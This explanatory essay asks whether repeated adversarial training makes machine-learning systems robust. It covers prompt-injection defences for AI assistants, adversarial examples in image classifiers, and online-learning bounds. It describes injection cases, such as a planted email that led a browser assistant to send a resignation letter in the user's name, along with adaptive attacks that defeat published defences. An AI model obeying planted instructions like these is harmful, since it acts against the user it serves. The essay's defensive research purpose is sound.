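# Does Repeated Adversarial Exposure During Training Make Learned Systems More Robust?

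## What robustness means and how training can change it

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning systems harder to fool. Developers look for inputs on which a system fails, pair each one with the right answer (or with a reward for the right behaviour), and train the system further on these pairs. Researchers tried it on image classifiers in 2013, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it on the language models they sell. Developers usually work in rounds, attacking the model, training it on the attacks that succeeded, and then attacking it again. It remains an open question whether the trained system resists attacks in general or only those its developers tried.

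For example, the language model in an email assistant reads the user's request and incoming emails together, and it does not perfectly separate instructions from data. A stranger can therefore try to direct the assistant by putting instructions in an email to the user. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to override the instructions it should follow. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own tests of its browser assistant. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but while working on it the assistant read a planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

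Google DeepMind has run the attack-and-train loop on Gemini, its family of language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built automated attackers, used them to write many thousands of injections, and trained Gemini 2.5 to continue with the user's task when it encountered one. The team then tested Gemini 2.5 against attacks it had tuned on the older Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

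The lower number could have three explanations, which can all be partly true. The new model may have learned a general defence, so that it treats the text of an email as information, never as an order, however the attacker words it. It may have learned to recognise only the attacks in its training data and their close relatives, in which case an unfamiliar approach would still get through. Or selecting certain models, attacks or tests may have made the number look good, when the model is not much harder to break than before. Only a general defence would protect a user from an attacker who has heard about the training and changes tactics.

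### Worst cases and the attacker's limits

Robustness is how well a system keeps its intended behaviour on inputs chosen to make it fail. It concerns worst cases, whereas the usual measures of quality, such as accuracy on ordinary emails, are averages. The two can differ greatly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will almost certainly report that the system never fails. An attacker who can use each failed attempt to choose the next input may need only a few thousand attempts.

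For an image classifier the idea has a standard formula. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L a measure of how wrong its answer is. The attacker may replace x with any x′ that differs from it by less than some small amount ε. The worst-case loss is then

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over every x′ within ε of x.

This quantity is the damage from the worst change the attacker could make to each image, averaged over all images. Adversarial training tries to find the classifier that minimizes it. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate an ordinary average, but nobody can check every possible altered image x′, so evaluators have to search for the most damaging one. A weak search underestimates the maximum damage and makes the classifier look more robust than it is, which causes much of the trouble in this field.

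The ε in the formula is part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with one, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivial to disprove by assuming an attacker with unlimited powers. For the email assistant, Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker can plant text where the assistant will read it, but cannot change the user's own request and does not know the private data in advance. A different threat model covers jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get a model to give help it is trained to refuse. An attack that breaks the rules of the threat model doesn't refute the defence, though it may show that the defence was designed for the wrong attacks.

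People who work in computer security almost always assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Designers may rely on a secret key or password, since they can replace it after a leak, but they should not count on the design staying secret.

Robustness is usually measured by attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker causes the intended failure. The rate per attempt can be very different from the rate per test case. If each attempt on an assistant independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in browser use and still called it a meaningful risk.

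Measures of robustness should also account for an attacker's ability to choose a different attack for each image. If one attack fools a classifier on half the test images and another fools it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use either one can fool the classifier on every image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends scoring each image against the attack that works best on it.

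An assistant can also achieve a low attack success rate by doing very little. A model that ignores everything in the inbox would resist every planted email, but it would be useless for handling email. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security, and they also tested Gemini 2.5 on ordinary tasks.

### Three tests of a trained model

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail in order to find its faults. In one round, developers red-team the current model and then train it on the successful attacks. For a language model, this training takes two main forms. Developers can write the response they wanted and train the model to imitate it, or let the model respond and reward it when it resists the attack and finishes the task.

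Either way, training adjusts the model's weights to make the desired behaviour more likely on that input. The same weights determine what the model does on every other input, so its behaviour changes there too, to an extent that is hard to predict. If every planted email in the training data sounds urgent, a model can score perfectly by refusing orders that sound urgent, and it will then follow an order in a calm planted email. Nothing in the procedure forces the model to learn what its developers intended, which was to recognise that the order came from a stranger.

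The least demanding test of robustness reuses the attacks seen in training. The test is worth running because a model that fails it has not learned to resist even those attacks, but a model could pass by memorising them.

A stricter test uses held-out attacks, which the developers keep out of training, so memorising single examples no longer helps. How strict the test is depends on how far these attacks lie from the training data. They may be new wordings of an old trick, or the same trick in a program the model never met in training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an account of OpenAI's automated attacker, reports separately on attacks from the training distribution, on held-out tasks and on attacks by people. The Gemini replay also used held-out attacks, since its prompts involved five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. Memorising therefore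 does not fully explain the fall from 92% to 18%, and the new model had learned something that carried over to tools it had not practised on.

The strictest of the three tests uses a new attacker who adapts to the finished defence after training has ended. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares this final attack to the test data that machine-learning researchers set aside until a model is complete. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that "the ultimate judge of a defense is whether it works against real attacks".

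Gemini 2.5 did much worse than in the replay when Shi and colleagues restarted their search against it. The strongest of their three methods succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0, and 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario, down from 100%. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The two weaker methods also succeeded less often in both scenarios, so the training, or something else about the new model, did give some protection. But the team writes that the replay alone would have led it to overrate the model.

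Gemini is not unusual in this respect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which had been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Attacks tuned against a defended model can be weaker than attacks tuned against the undefended version. Shi and colleagues compared the two over 24 pairings of defence and attack method, and in eight of them the older attacks, made without any knowledge of the defence, did better. The likely reason is that some defences disrupt the signal that guides the attacker's search without removing the weakness. A new search can then fail where an attack tuned against the undefended model still works. A careful evaluator therefore runs both kinds of attack. Even then, failure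 to break the model is only evidence of robustness, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the attacker tried. Once developers train on what an attacker found, they need another attacker, or at least a new search, to judge the result.

### Learning and selection

None of these tests fully addresses the possibility that the process merely picked out a good-looking number. Suppose four friends run ten kilometres together every week, in 40, 50, 60 and 70 minutes, so their average is 55. A year later the average is 50. All four may have trained hard and become five minutes faster, or the slowest may have given up running while the other three stayed exactly as fast as before. Someone who sees only the average can't tell which happened.

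A learning effect is an improvement that happens because an individual system or organisation has changed. A selection effect is a change in a group's average that happens because some members left or someone chose among them, though none of them changed. The old belief that trial by fire makes organisations strong could likewise describe either effect.

Adversarial training alters the model, so some learning nearly always occurs. That learning may be narrow, which is a separate worry. Choosing among trained models can also make robustness appear to improve. Suppose a company trains twenty equally robust candidate models, and 20% of attacks would succeed against each in the long run. It tests each model on a separate random batch of 100 attacks and releases the best scorer. By luck alone, that model will typically show an attack success rate of about 12% or 13%, and the rate will move back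 towards 20% on the next batch. Shi and colleagues say that their work did not influence the choice of the final Gemini model beyond the normal selection process, so this selection effect is less of a concern in their case.

Selection among attacks is harder to avoid. If attacks were collected because they worked on the old model, almost any different model will do better against them. The effect can be large. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered images of handwritten digits until one small network misclassified every one of them. A somewhat larger network, which also had no adversarial training, misclassified 6.6% of the same images. A replay test would have made the larger network look well defended, even though nothing had been done to defend it. Other pairs of networks gave figures from 2% to 87%, so the effect is erratic. Wallace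 and colleagues found in 2026 that attacks on language models also do not always carry over from one model to another.

This could explain some of Gemini's fall from 92% to 18%. Replaying the same attacks on a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would help separate the two causes. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 cannot separate them, because the two generations also differ in many other ways.

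### From adversarial examples to production models

Most defences against adversarial examples have passed the easier tests but failed against attackers who adapt to the defence. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013 for images with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They also trained a network on a pool of such images that they kept refreshing, but producing them was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method fast enough to make new examples against the current version of the model throughout training. Many other defences followed. By 2020 researchers knew that they should test against adaptive attackers, and tried to, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got around thirteen recently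 published defences. Tseng and colleagues found the same problem in 2024 with defences for programs that play the board game Go. In 2025 developers applied adversarial training to widely used language models, with Gemini 2.5 in the spring and OpenAI's browser assistant in December. OpenAI has trained each of its production models since GPT-5.2 against automated attackers. Anthropic adds each attack that succeeds on a current model to a library that informs the training of later ones, according to its article *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

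Reported attack success rates have become very low. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 5, a summer 2026 model, which show no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. This is real progress on those tests, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers do, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of a little over 2%, and attackers do not choose their methods at random.

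## How adversarial training works in image classifiers

Image classifiers are the simplest systems for studying the attack-and-train loop. Every training picture has a correct label, the attacker's limits can be written in one line of mathematics, and a program can produce the attacks, so researchers can run the loop many thousands of times. Most of the evidence comes from two small benchmarks. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, frog and truck.

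### The objective

Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst-case loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole task as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The average E, the image x, its label y and the loss L are the same as in the formula for the worst-case loss. The new symbols are θ for the network's weights, D for the source of the images and labels, and δ for the attacker's change, a list of numbers to add to the pixels. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every δ that changes each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") limit. It caps the largest single change but lets the attacker alter every pixel.

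Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker responds to the weights the developer chooses. If training could push the loss close to zero for every δ in S, no permitted change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to search for one. Mądry and colleagues wanted this kind of guarantee rather than defences against particular known attacks.

Adversarial training aims to find weights that keep a classifier's answer correct when an attacker makes small changes to its inputs. For example, a classifier with two inputs might multiply each by a weight, add the results and answer "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the inputs are (1, 1) and "yes" is correct. With weights (2, −1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 lowers the first and raises the second, giving (0.5, 1.5). The score falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the answer changes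 to "no". With weights (2, 0), the original score is 2 and only the first input affects it. The attacker can lower the score only to 1, so the answer remains "yes".

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the general rule for linear classifiers in 2014. The score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the first classifier and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the second. That sum grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so thousands of tiny changes that each lower the score can add up to a large fall.

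Random changes have no such effect, because they raise the score about as often as they lower it and mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on randomly altered MNIST digits with one trained on attacked digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training with two kinds of random noise left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%, whereas training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%. The benefit therefore came from looking for the worst change, and little of it came from seeing altered images as such.

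### Searching for the attack and updating the weights

In a linear classifier the signs of the weights give away the worst change. In a deep network the worst change differs from image to image, and the attacker has to search for it. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single large step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small ones:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y) ) ].

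The search starts from a random point within the allowed distance ε of the original image. The program computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which shows whether increasing each colour value would raise or lower the loss. It keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value ends up more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. The program then repeats these steps from the new point.

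In the two-input example, each step is 0.2 and, for simplicity, the first step starts from the original input. The input moves from (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.2) and then to (0.6, 1.4). A third step would reach (0.4, 1.6), which is outside the limit of 0.5, so the projection moves it back to (0.5, 1.5). The score drops from 1 to 0.4, then to −0.2, and then to −0.5.

Training then updates the weights as usual, but with the attacked image in place of the original and the label unchanged. In the example, training has to raise the score on (0.5, 1.5). Each weight affects the score in proportion to its input, so the second weight rises three times as fast as the first. When the second weight has risen from −1 to 0, the first has risen only from 2 to about 2.33, and the classifier is close to (2, 0). An update on the unattacked input (1, 1) would have raised both weights equally.

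The program then attacks the next batch of images using the new weights. A round in this setting is one batch, and over a hundred passes through the training images, the network trains on a hundred new attacks on each image.

Each update ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this for smooth functions. Under the theorem, a step that lowers the loss at the current worst δ is also in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not perfectly smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall consistently during training.

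"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also tested whether projected gradient descent (PGD) was missing much worse attacks. For each of several test images, PGD was restarted from 100,000 random points. The searches ended at many different altered images, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that an attacker who follows gradients won't find anything far more damaging, though it can't rule out an isolated, more damaging image that no gradient leads to.

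What the network learned depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at larger values of ε, the networks fitted the narrow range of images that attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. Training on seven-step PGD worked much better. The resulting CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unattacked test images, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Accuracy was 86.0% when the attack images were prepared on a normally trained copy of the network, so testing only with those images would have missed nearly all of the remaining weakness.

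### More images and more passes

An accuracy of 46% under attack was a large advance in 2017, since attacks of this size typically reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that the remaining failures came mostly from robustness not generalizing to new images. Their CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on almost all of its training images, but its accuracy under attack on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower.

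They also proved that a shortage of data alone can cause a gap of this kind. Their example has two classes of points in d dimensions, each a cloud around its own centre. With suitable settings, a single labelled example is enough to build a classifier that gets 99% of ordinary points right, but any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √d to resist changes of a fixed size in every coordinate. Goodfellow's rule for linear classifiers helps to explain why. A classifier built from one example has a random error in each of its d weights. On ordinary points those errors largely cancel, but an attacker can make them add up by pushing each coordinate in the direction that its weight makes harmful. Averaging over more examples shrinks the errors.

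For an image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55. Photographs are far more complicated than two clouds, so this number indicates only the scale. Experiments showed an effect in the same direction. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. MNIST was a special case because its pixels are nearly all black or white. A network can round each pixel to the nearer extreme and wipe out a small change, so success on MNIST was a poor guide to success on photographs.

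When new images are scarce, extra passes through the old ones improve robustness up to a point and then reduce it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robustness throughout training. Shortly after the hundredth pass, when the schedule first cut the size of the weight updates, the network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. By the end of training it misclassified 51.4%, although its performance on attacked training images was still improving. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5% at the end of training.

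Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. Each pass used new attacks on the same photographs, and the network learned to resist attacks on those particular photographs. Ordinary deep networks rarely have this problem, and developers usually train them for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies, and none of them alone did better than stopping early. With early stopping, the 2017 method had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% of TRADES, a celebrated later method. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms over three years came from when people stopped training.

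The 43.2% figure includes a small selection effect because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training. Using a separate set of images for that choice would avoid the problem. Chance variation on a test set of 10,000 images is only about half a percentage point, so it can't explain the eight-point gap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same peak and decline.

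### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proposes an explanation based on an artificial task.

Each item in the task has a label of +1 or −1 and a long list of features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is barely informative alone. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on that average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean from 0.03 to −0.03,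 which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the first feature, which is either +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this tradeoff holds for every classifier in their task. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate in both cases. An adversarially trained classifier has to stop using the weak features, even though they carry real information, much as the two-input classifier had to stop using its second coordinate.

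Researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble this task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", because images of different classes that lie close together are so rare that none appear in the test sets. If so, a classifier could be both accurate and robust on these benchmarks, but current training methods fail to find it. Tsipras and colleagues found that the effect on ordinary accuracy depends on the amount of data. With few training images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on MNIST, and it began to reduce it only as the training set grew.

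In practice, adversarial training still reduces accuracy on unattacked images, but by less than it used to. The most robust CIFAR-10 network of 2024 classified 93.68% of these images correctly, while the best ordinary networks were close to 100%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy robust models lose, points out that leaderboards of ordinary models mix many network designs, so such comparisons are rough and not all of the gap comes from adversarial training.

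### How far scale has taken the scores

Researchers compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. AutoAttack remains the standard test, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard for the usual CIFAR-10 task with the limit of 8 out of 255. These models were published between 2018 and 2024.

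*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a ranking with a 2024 model in first place. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues describe that model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained it to 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from a previous best of about 71%. The 2017 network reached 45.8% against a weaker attack, so the gain over those seven years was at least 27.9 points.

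Much of the improvement came from scale. The 2024 network trained on 500 million samples, most of them made by image generators, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The generated images eased the shortage of data that Schmidt and colleagues had described. Because every image was attacked during training, each step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

To find out how much further this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on artificial datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the results. For images of perfect quality it reduces to

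L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

In this formula, L is the loss, which combines performance on attacked and unattacked images, N is the number of weights, and D now stands for the number of training images. The constants A, B, α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the network grows or training images are added. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fitted formula also predicted the loss well for networks trained on two artificial datasets that were not used in the fitting, and it implied that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%.

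Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach human performance, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but returns were already diminishing steeply within the range they measured.

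The floor exists partly because some attacks change what an image appears to show. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network, and they also misclassified many of them. If we assume they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their labelled object, and some of these now looked like a different animal or vehicle. Without those images, the network's accuracy was 79.49% and the human estimate was 96.46%.

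Three researchers from the same team are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network, so the result does not show how people would fare against an attack designed for them. It does reveal a flaw in the threat model. The limit of 8 out of 255 is mathematically precise, but it allows changes that turn a picture of a horse into a picture of something else, and the benchmark then counts a sensible answer as a mistake.

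### Attacks outside the allowed set

All of these scores concern an attacker who stays within S. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) also allowed the attacker another kind of change. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against small changes to every pixel, of at most 4 out of 255, and it reached 71.0% accuracy under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total change and can concentrate it on a few pixels. It fell to 8.7% when the alternative was to rotate and shift the picture slightly.

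The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how training against one attack can leave a network vulnerable to another. The robust classifier in that task relies only on the first feature, so an attacker allowed to change a single feature by 2 can fool it by turning +1 into −1. The same change to one feature has little effect on the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features, but tiny shifts to all of them defeat it. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a task of this form, no classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks is better than guessing.

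Training against two kinds of attack works better on real images. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on both small changes and concentrated ones, it kept 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could use either. The best possible result was 66.2%, the score of a network trained only on concentrated changes. Training on a second kind of attack therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, with a moderate shortfall of 5.1 points. But when an attacker combined a partial rotation with partial pixel changes, the accuracy of a network trained on both rotations and pixel changes fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

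Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST against three kinds of pixel change, using gradients to find the attacks. The network learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which is a sound defence against small changes. This also made the gradient zero for most pixels, so the search failed to find larger, concentrated changes. The training loss looked good because repeated training had partly disabled the search, but the network was still vulnerable, and attacks that didn't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

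Protection can sometimes be proved to extend to a new kind of change. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), which studies how to update a classifier as new attacks appear, cites earlier proofs that guaranteed robustness to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes implies some robustness to changes limited by any ℓp norm between them. These proofs don't cover rotations or stickers.

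Recent experiments with unfamiliar attacks have given mixed results. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models on six types of altered image, including noise, masks and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Adversarial fine-tuning helped the models cope with structural changes to the images but not with changes of colour. *Generalist++* (2025) reports gains over other forms of adversarial training on blurring, brightness changes and similar corruptions that were absent from training, though these come from the camera or the weather rather than from an attacker. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that most fine-tuned networks are ineffective against adversarial patches, which are printed or pasted patterns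 that an attacker places in a scene, when the patch differs from those in training.

### What repetition buys

Adversarial training works much better when the attacker changes the search method but keeps to the same set of allowed changes. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be only about one point lower than under a strong PGD attack, even though AutoAttack includes methods not used in training. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports a larger transfer from PGD to AutoAttack. It adds extra inputs, trained only against PGD, to the vision model DINOv2, and these raised the largest model's accuracy on AutoAttack images from 1.8% to 60.1%. The paper's description of the test suggests that the images were made by attacking the undefended models. If so, an attack aimed at the defended model might well lower its accuracy further.

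When the threat model is fixed and exact, repeated adversarial training can make a network resistant to attack methods the developers never used. Each round supplies another bad point from the same set S, and a network that handles enough of them has learned something about S as a whole. The search must be strong enough to find the bad points, and training needs new images because further passes over old ones eventually make the network worse. After 500 million samples, the best network still failed on a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

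Developers of an email assistant have a harder problem. Under their threat model, a stranger can write any text in the planted message, so they can't limit their search for the worst message to a small, well-defined set of variations on a normal email.

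## How many rounds of attack theory says are needed

Learning theory can put an upper bound on the number of successful attacks a developer has to see before a model stops failing. The bound depends on how many rules the model might follow, whether one of them is perfect, and how good the attacker is. In most of the results, an adversary chooses inputs one at a time, and a learner answers yes or no to each and then finds out whether it was right.

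### Eliminating wrong rules

Suppose an email filter checks each message for 20 warning signs, such as an unknown sender or a request for money. The right rule is to flag any message that shows at least one sign from a certain list, but nobody knows which of the 20 signs are on the list. Each sign is either on it or not, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidate rules.

In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) analysed the halving algorithm, which keeps every rule that agrees with all the verdicts so far and gives the answer that most of those rules support. Each time that answer is wrong, the algorithm discards at least half of the remaining rules. It never discards the perfect rule, so a learner that starts with N rules makes at most log₂ N errors (20 for the filter), however many messages arrive.

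An adversary can force all 20 errors here. It sends 20 messages, each with a different single sign, and declares every answer wrong. It can always do this because some list of signs fits any set of 20 verdicts. Other sets of rules are much easier to learn. If exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of signs is dangerous, there are just as many rules, but halving makes at most one error because it lets everything through until the dangerous combination arrives.

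Littlestone also showed that these errors correspond to successful attacks. The learner submits its whole rule, an attacker returns an input on which the rule fails, and the learner revises the rule. The number of submissions is at most one more than the number of errors, so the filter needs at most 21 submissions, and no attack works on the last one. Each round produces one attack, whereas developers usually collect many attacks on one version of a model before updating it. The bound guarantees little benefit from the extra attacks, because they may all exploit the same error.

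A developer also can't use the bound to predict when the errors will come. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat a familiar input any number of times and then switch to one that the learner can't yet handle. A long run without a successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the 20 errors are used up.

Halving is impractical for a large neural network. A billion 16-bit weights allow up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, which is more networks than any computer could poll, and the bound would be 16 billion errors. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) notes that halving can run efficiently in certain structured cases. Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, gives each warning sign a weight instead of keeping a list of rules. When it wrongly lets a message through, it doubles the weights of the signs in that message, and when it wrongly flags one,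 it sets those weights to zero. If k of n signs matter, Winnow makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 errors. With three relevant signs among 1,048,576, the limit is 122 errors. A modest number of attacks can therefore be enough when the right rule is simple and the learner suits it.

### Endless errors on a line

Counting the rules gives only an upper limit on errors, and no limit when there are infinitely many rules. The exact number of errors that an adversary can force is called the Littlestone dimension. It is the largest d for which the adversary can plan d questions, each of which may depend on the earlier verdicts, so that every possible series of verdicts fits one of the rules. The adversary can then call the learner wrong d times without contradicting itself. Littlestone proved that the best learner makes no more than d errors.

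The standard example is a cutoff on a line, where the rule answers yes to every number at or above the cutoff and no to every number below it. With 1,048,576 possible cutoffs, the dimension is 20, as it was for the filter. If the cutoff can be any number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite. The adversary first asks about 0.5. If the learner answers yes, the adversary declares this wrong, which places the cutoff above 0.5, and asks about 0.75. If the learner answers no, the adversary declares that wrong, which places the cutoff at 0.5 or lower, and asks about 0.25. Every interval has a midpoint, so the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever.

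A learner in this position can still do very well on average. After 20 errors, the cutoff's possible range is less than a millionth of the line, so a random number between 0 and 1 will almost never fall inside it. Performance on random inputs depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that this is only 1 for cutoffs on a line. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) finds that a learner who chooses the order of the questions needs to make no more than two errors. The endless errors come from an adversary who keeps choosing inputs from the small region still in doubt, as a good attacker does.

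Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a cutoff stored in 64 bits would allow at most 64 errors. A more useful limit applies when the correct rule separates the inputs by a margin. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) considers linear classifiers whose input and weight vectors have length at most 1. If one of these classifiers puts every input on the correct side with a score at least μ from zero, the relevant dimension is 1/μ², however many coordinates the inputs have. A margin of 0.1 gives 100, and a margin of 0.01 gives 10,000. An attacker who can push inputs closer to the boundary reduces the margin and makes many more errors possible.

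Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, extends the theory to altered inputs. The adversary shows the learner an altered input, the learner answers, and only then does the adversary reveal the original and its label. Each question in the adversary's plan is now a pair of originals that it could alter into the same input. The length of the longest plan again equals the best possible number of errors. Ashkezari also considers a learner who knows only that the true threat model is on a finite list. The upper limits on errors grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so considering a thousand threat models instead of ten raises them relatively little.

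### Learning by calling an attacker

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines what a learner can guarantee when, like the developers of an email assistant, it can't list the allowed changes and can only call an attacker. The paper first assumes a perfect attacker. Given a model and a labelled example, this attacker either returns an allowed change that fools the model or correctly reports that none exists.

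Their simplest method, CycleRobust, cycles through the training examples and calls the attacker on each. It updates the model whenever an attack succeeds and stops after a full pass with no successes. Each success is an error of the kind Littlestone counted, so if the rules have dimension 20, at most 20 attacks can succeed. With 1,000 training examples, the method needs at most 21 passes, or 21,000 calls to the attacker.

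With enough training examples, the final model will also resist attacks on most new examples. At most 20 attacked examples determine the model, so the other 980 or more act much like test examples it has passed. Rice and colleagues' image networks lacked this protection against overfitting because every attacked image could influence their weights.

Montasser and colleagues proved that even a learner that knows everything about ordinary inputs needs at least about 10 calls to the attacker in the case of a million cutoffs, because it has to work out which of a million possible sets of changes it faces. They also proved that learning from a perfect attacker is possible only when the Littlestone dimension is finite. That dimension is infinite when the cutoff can be anywhere on the line, so no number of calls can guarantee robustness against every possible set of changes. A learner that knows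 the set in advance can still learn to be robust, because a finite VC dimension is then enough.

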